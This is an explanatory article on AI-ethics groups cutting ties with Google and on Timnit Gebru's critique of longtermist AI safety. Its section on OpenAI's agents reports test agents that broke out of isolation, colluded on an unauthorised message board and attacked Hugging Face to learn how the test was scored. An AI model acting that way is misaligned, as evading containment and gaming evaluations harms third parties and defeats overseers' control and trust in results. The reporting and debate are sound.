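On 10 May, Black in AI, Queer in AI, and Widening NLP (2021) jointly ended their sponsorship relationship with Google. Queer in AI supports LGBTQ researchers, and Widening NLP supports under-represented groups in language processing. In a joint statement, the three groups condemned the dismissals of Gebru, Mitchell and April Christina Curley, who recruited Black engineers. They argued that organisations that bring people into a field also have a duty to protect them from mistreatment there, and that Google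 had set a dangerous precedent for research critical of a company's products.

This was an official act of Black in AI, but it concerned the treatment of Gebru, the group's co-founder and recent president, so an outsider has some reason to wonder whether the group would have done the same for a stranger. It looks less like a personal favour because it also included Mitchell and Curley, and two groups that Gebru had not founded.

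The three groups asked Google to allow research critical of its products, to hire more diverse staff and to respect the data rights of Indigenous and minority communities. They also offered to meet the company's leaders. They told Google to start its changes to research policy with the demands of Google Walkout, an employee group.

That made it hard to say what would count as compliance. In March, Google Walkout had urged universities to refuse Google's money until the company accepted research standards that outsiders could enforce. The group also made demands that Google could not have met alone. It wanted conferences to reject papers edited by company lawyers, and VentureBeat reported that it called for stronger legal protection for whistleblowers.

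### What the refusal cost

Over the previous year Google had given $20,000 to Queer in AI and $15,000 to Widening NLP, according to WIRED figures repeated in The Next Web's *AI diversity groups snub future funding from Google over staff treatment* (2021). If Black in AI had been receiving about $20,000, it gave up roughly 2% of what it raised in 2020, or enough for about six travel grants. It may have been receiving more, and it also lost the chance to ask for larger sums later. Its contributions peaked in 2022, so the loss did no obvious damage.

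In its statement, Black in AI did not ask members to leave Google or turn down its jobs, so early-career researchers did not directly lose opportunities over a dispute they had not started. Google Walkout had gone further, urging potential recruits to refuse to work there. A paper on translating African languages at the 2023 workshop had a Google co-author, and William Isaac of Google DeepMind sits on Black in AI's advisory board.

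Black in AI continued to take money from other technology companies. Meta and Microsoft were among its sponsors in 2022, and Black in AI (2023) again listed Microsoft as a funder. Taking this money is consistent with the statement, which objected to what one company had done, but fits less well with an argument that Abebe made in her own name in December 2020, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *From whistleblower laws to unions* (2020). She thought that one researcher might keep a funder's interests out of their work, but that a whole community dependent on the same funder would gradually come to serve it. That argument applies to Microsoft as much as to Google. Abebe had herself held doctoral funding from Google and Facebook, according to MD4SG, the reading group she co-founded.

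There is good evidence for this kind of drift in medicine. *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) cites reviews which found that company-funded drug trials were more likely to favour the company, even when the methods were sound. But a company has more direct influence over a drug trial it funds than over a workshop where reviewers choose the papers. A workshop sponsor mainly gains goodwill and a chance to recruit, so goodwill was most of what Black in AI could withhold.

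FAccT had just as much trouble applying a consistent standard to sponsors. Its steering committee voted to reject Google and Meta as sponsors for 2022, according to *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review* (Barocas and Hildebrandt, 2023). The conference still took $75,000 that year from DeepMind, which had the same parent company as Google, and companies supplied 71% of its sponsorship money. Barocas and Hildebrandt worried that such votes might exclude only companies with a recent scandal and accept similar ones.

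### Google's response and Gebru's later view

Google announced some changes in February 2021, after Gebru left but before the three groups made their demands. Dean apologised for not handling her exit "with more sensitivity", and Google added progress on diversity to senior executives' performance reviews. This partly answered Gebru's complaint that nobody held leaders responsible for diversity.

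Google instead moved to restrict research freedom. A source at the company told Simonite that papers on sensitive or commercial subjects would need more input from lawyers and product teams. Google has not publicly accepted outside enforcement of its research standards, the central demand that it could have met on its own. There is also no public sign that its leaders accepted the offer of a meeting. In 2023, Black in AI's list of funders still did not include Google.

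Dean admitted in May 2021 that Google's reputation had suffered among people interested in AI ethics. The three groups may have added to the damage, but the petition, Mitchell's dismissal and FAccT's suspension of Google's sponsorship had all come first.

Gebru concluded that she could not change such a company from within. While raising money for the institute that became DAIR, she told Simonite that researchers needed an alternative to being paid by the Defense Department or Google. In a 2026 interview with Scientific American, she called AI research "corporate-driven and sloppy" and argued that neither companies nor the military should fund it. She pointed to Te Hiku Media, a small New Zealand organisation that builds language tools on its own computers instead of renting Google's or Amazon's.

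This standard is much stricter than Black in AI's. Foundations are the obvious alternative source of money, and DAIR started with grants from several, including MacArthur and Ford, which also support Black in AI. But Barocas and Hildebrandt point out that many foundations began with industrial fortunes and invest their endowments in the stock market, often in the same companies that researchers are trying to avoid.

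## Timnit Gebru's criticism of longtermist AI safety, and the replies

Gebru distrusts the people who pay for AI research, including philanthropists, especially those who fund work on existential risk. In November 2022, just after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, she wrote a WIRED essay, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of effective altruism's biggest donors. She argued that money meant to save humanity from AI had helped pay for a race to build harmful systems.

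In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a conversation with the philosopher Émile Torres, Gebru recalled hearing the longtermist case for working on AI over ten years earlier. She thought it was ridiculous but could ignore it while its supporters were on the fringe of the field.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on existential risk, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The letter cited *Stochastic Parrots*. Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and their co-author Angelina McMillan-Major replied within days. Like the letter's signatories, they wanted to restrain AI companies, but they disagreed about what the danger was. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for AI-generated media, but objected to its "fearmongering and AI hype",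 according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they asked regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

Gebru and Torres published their fullest account in a 2024 paper that popularised the acronym TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to take people beyond their biological limits, and extropians and cosmists imagine new kinds of minds spreading through space. Singularitarians expect machines to surpass human intelligence fairly soon. Rationalists form a community devoted to better reasoning, and many of them worry about AI.

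Gebru returned to the subject in a podcast interview with Gil Duran in November 2026. Her book, *Deep Unlearning*, is due in early 2027. Her criticism includes five claims that a reader can accept or reject separately.

### Attention to present harms

One claim is that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. Mitchell called it a privilege to ignore "active harms right now" in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. *Big bang, low bar* recounts a similar complaint that the editors of *Nature* made in 2023.

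Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim on 10,800 people in three online experiments. One group read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated the risks. Reading about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how it affected their views of immediate harms.

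| Experiment | Participants | Effect of the extinction stories on ratings of immediate harms |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | AI's capability to cause them rose 0.18 points out of 5 |
| May 2024 | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | Impact fell 0.42 and likelihood rose 0.36 points out of 10, neither statistically significant after correction |
| June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | No statistically significant change after correction |

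Hoes and Gilardi had to correct for multiple tests because they registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if all were false. The fall of 0.42, the only real hint of distraction, narrowly missed the corrected threshold, and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it.

These results are good evidence that a few stories about extinction do not make readers stop caring about bias. They show little about the effects on funding or lawmaking. People rated the two kinds of risk separately and could rate both highly, but money a foundation spends on one is not available for the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, also treats the effects on funding and regulation as an open question.

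Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found little sign in politics that concern about extinction distracts from AI's present harms. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk, though he signed a narrower law on advanced models in 2025. President Biden's executive order on AI also dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. Politicians can evidently attend to both, although nobody knows what they would have done if extinction had never come up. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so he has a stake in the answer, but he and his co-authors concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, cleaning racist text out of training data may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

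More recent evidence also counts against the simple claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. *AI May Threaten Humanity One Day* (Mollenkamp and Amistoso, 2026) described worries about data centres in Black and Brown communities while technology and government leaders were debating extinction. It cited a poll in which about 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment. That is a lot of concern about a present harm, though a single poll can't show whether it would have been higher without the debate about extinction.

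### Testing a system with no fixed purpose

Gebru and Torres also argue that nobody can properly test AGI for safety, because engineers test a product against its intended use and nobody has defined one for AGI. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru could count mistakes because the software had a single task. A system meant to do everything has no complete list of tasks to check. In a related position paper, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, including Mitchell, argue that the emphasis on AGI makes it harder for researchers to justify their goals (2025).

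The best reply is that general-purpose models already exist, so people have to test them. A tester doesn't need a definition of AGI to check whether a model helps to make a biological weapon, or whether it leaves the computer it is supposed to stay on. These tests can rule out some dangerous releases, and a failure is informative whatever the system is called, though passing them does not make a model safe for every use.

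Many AI safety researchers would accept most of Gebru's premise, since they also worry that companies are building systems whose behaviour nobody can predict. Gebru concludes that developers should instead build tools with narrow, well-defined purposes. Some safety researchers want to pause development, while others want better tests because they expect companies to continue anyway.

### The link to eugenics

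The most contentious part of the TESCREAL paper is its history. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Jaiswal (2025) explains how Gebru and Torres connect AGI to eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling heredity. Francis Galton and his followers wanted people with favoured traits to have more children, and others to have fewer. In the 1990s, a second wave of thinkers hoped new technology could improve people within a single generation. Transhumanism links eugenics to AGI because twentieth-century eugenicists developed it and AGI enthusiasts later took it up.

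Gebru and Torres also claim that the old prejudices survive. They point to a preoccupation with IQ and to leading figures who support the work of Charles Murray, an author widely criticised for his claims about race and intelligence. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* calls racism, sexism and ableism "widespread" in the movement to build AGI. Quotations from prominent people are good evidence of their own attitudes, but showing how common those attitudes are would require something like a survey.

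An idea's origin does not by itself make it false. Galton also developed the statistical method of correlation, which is just as useful for studying racial bias. Origins matter more when an idea rests mainly on its proponents' judgement, because their prejudices are then a reason to trust that judgement less. Numerical estimates of the chance of extinction often depend on such judgement. People can also accept an idea without noticing an old assumption behind it. If AI researchers inherited the belief that intelligence is a single quantity by which everyone can be ranked, they may too easily conclude that a machine with more of it would dominate us. The history is a reason to examine that inference, but it can't prove the inference wrong.

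In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan accepts that the label helps outsiders see assumptions that people in Silicon Valley share. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both expect AI to transform the future and want humanity's descendants to spread across the stars. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the beliefs as holding all of them. An effective altruist, for example, can fear AI and have no interest in transhumanism.

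Brennan also argues that the real dispute is about facts. This seems right for anyone who thinks the danger is large and near. A 1% chance of killing all eight billion people now alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths, without counting future people. Gebru's criticism of longtermism does not weaken that argument, which fails only if the 1% is much too high.

### A few rich donors

The claim that rich donors shape AI safety is the best documented. The Musk Foundation gave the Future of Life Institute about €3.5 million in 2021 and was its largest listed donor, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a 2025 position paper by Müller and Spielkamp for the watchdog AlgorithmWatch, gives a 2023 figure of $336 million for spending on AI safety by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Open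 Philanthropy's fellowship programme also placed an adviser with Martin Heinrich, one of four senators who led the US Senate's work on AI policy in 2023 and 2024.

Gebru told Truthdig that Anthropic had received hundreds of millions of dollars from effective altruism. The largest part, about $500 million from Bankman-Fried's companies, was an investment in shares. The investment fits her complaint about a race better than her complaint about research grants, because it helped build a company that now competes to make the most capable models.

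Donors can more easily choose which questions researchers ask than what answers they find. A team with a grant to study whether models deceive their users may find that models rarely do. Other sources of money have appeared, including the UK's Alignment Project, which is backed by several governments, companies and philanthropists. The same objection applies to AI ethics, since both DAIR and Black in AI depend on a few foundations. Gebru has good reason to say that AI safety reflects its donors' priorities, but to show that its findings are wrong, she would need evidence that independent researchers get different results.

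### Warnings from people who sell AI

In *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (Democracy Now!, 2026), Gebru accused Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei of marketing faulty systems as superintelligent while lobbying to regulate themselves. She called this "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape the rules that should restrain them. A month later, in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), she linked warnings of AI catastrophe to defence contracts and to plans by OpenAI and Anthropic to sell shares to the public. She interprets the companies' message as a claim that AI will bring utopia if they control it and an apocalypse if somebody else does.

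A warning can be both profitable and true, so the companies' interests are a reason to check whether people without those interests give the same warning, and several do. Goudarzi (2023) reported that more than 350 people signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk in May 2023, including Altman and Geoffrey Hinton, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto. Hinton had just left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company.

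*Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (Gilman, 2026) recounts that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance of extinction this decade above 10%, though Hubinger is a less independent witness because he still works there. Giving up a well-paid job is good evidence of sincerity, but sincere people can be badly wrong about a probability that nobody can measure.

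Gebru's recollections also complicate the marketing explanation. She told Duran that in 2015 she asked Musk why he feared AI more than climate change, and he replied that only AI could kill every human. OpenAI had nothing to sell then. Swoboda and colleagues add that the tobacco and energy industries usually played down the dangers of their products. An AI company that advertises its product's danger may attract investors, but it also makes regulation more likely.

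The charge of lobbying for self-regulation has fitted Amodei less well since November 2026, when he proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Such rules might still favour Anthropic if smaller rivals could not afford to comply. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", a phrase Gebru also uses, though her politics are very different. Whether it is accurate depends on details such as whether small developers are exempt and whether injured people can still sue.

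### OpenAI's agents and the evidence of 2026

Gebru told Duran that she kept having to explain to journalists that "magical machine gods don't exist". Four months earlier, in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Mitchell went to work there after Google.

The nonprofit evaluator METR published a brief investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

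This is strong evidence for part of what AI safety researchers had feared. Without godlike abilities, the agents pursued an aim that their operators had not given them, worked together and got past the barriers around them. This was not a full loss of control, because the agents apparently still depended on computers that people could switch off.

The attack is much weaker evidence about the risk of extinction. To threaten humanity, agents would have to survive attempts to shut them down, gain far more resources and kill people on an enormous scale. In an October review, METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models had been low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. That reassurance doesn't extend to much more capable models.

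Gebru can fairly read the same event as an example of what she criticizes, in which a company ran an unreliable product with poor safeguards and other people suffered the consequences. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was foreseeable. A lawsuit is close to the remedy she wants, though this one concerns the sort of accident that safety researchers predicted. Her position is weakest where she treats fear of powerful AI as mere salesmanship, because a system can be both unreliable and dangerously capable.

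### Other views around Black in AI

Black in AI does not appear to have taken a position on longtermism or existential risk. Its white paper for the Congressional Black Caucus's policy work dealt with more immediate concerns, such as health care and education. The people now associated with the group approach AI safety differently from Gebru.

Alondra Nelson criticised AI safety two years before she joined the board, but she wanted to broaden the field. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), an editorial in *Science*, the philosopher Seth Lazar and Nelson argued that technical fixes alone could not make AI safe, because harm also depends on the companies and institutions that use it. They did not think technologists alone should decide which risks count. They shared Gebru's concern about power but did not claim, as she did, that the fear of catastrophe is mostly hype.

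Chinasa Okolo, who leads Black in AI's policy work, helped write the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which Yoshua Bengio chaired with the support of 30 countries. The report assesses bias, privacy and job losses alongside biological weapons and loss of control, and describes wide disagreement among experts about loss of control. Okolo's participation suggests that she thinks the two sets of problems belong in one assessment, though it doesn't commit her to any estimate of extinction risk.

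Koyejo has questioned one reason for alarm, the reports that models suddenly gain new skills as they grow. Such jumps would worry safety researchers because a dangerous skill could arrive without warning. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Koyejo found that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the tests.

If a model must get all ten digits of a sum right to score a point, and has an independent probability *p* of getting each digit right, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰. When *p* rises from 80% to 95%, the score rises from 11% to 60%, although the model improved only moderately on each digit. Counting correct digits would have given more warning. The jump still matters in practice, since a hacker who needs ten steps to succeed gains nothing from completing nine.

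Koyejo also co-wrote *DecodingTrust* (2023), which tested OpenAI's models for stereotypes, unfairness and privacy leaks as well as resistance to deliberate attack. GPT-4 usually did better than GPT-3.5 on standard tests but was easier to mislead with malicious instructions, apparently because it followed instructions more closely.

### How separate the two fields are

Work like *DecodingTrust* is fairly unusual. *Mind the Gap!* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined co-authorship in 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics from twelve machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80% of collaborations stayed within one field. About 5% of the papers supplied over 85% of the links between the two fields, so contact depends on a small number of people.

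If the fields were the same size and people chose co-authors at random, only half of collaborations would stay within one field. Some separation is normal because people work with colleagues who have similar training, so it doesn't necessarily reflect hostility. The study also leaves out what either field publishes elsewhere.

AI ethics and AI safety also overlap more in what they study than in who does the work. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers on AI safety and found a great deal of practical work on current systems, such as making them more reliable and easier to understand. Gebru's criticism of longtermists does not apply to most of that work.

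AlgorithmWatch has tried to take a position between the camps. Müller and Spielkamp take long-term risks seriously but refuse to treat AGI as inevitable or as the main question. They would start with human rights, democratic control and evidence from particular places, and use forecasts only as a supplement. Their main objection to longtermism is that if a speculative probability is multiplied by an almost unlimited number of future people, the result will outweigh any present injustice. This is a good objection to that calculation, but it doesn't apply to Coxon's warning, which is about people alive now.

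Müller and Spielkamp also suggest that violations of human rights could weaken democracy, leave countries less able to cooperate and so make a later catastrophe harder to prevent. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) similarly argues that the social and political harms of today's AI could worsen other threats to humanity's survival. For example, a government that has lost public trust through online falsehoods would struggle to contain a pandemic. If that chain of events is at all likely, even someone who cares only about extinction has a reason to fund work on present harms, though nobody has yet reliably estimated how likely it is.
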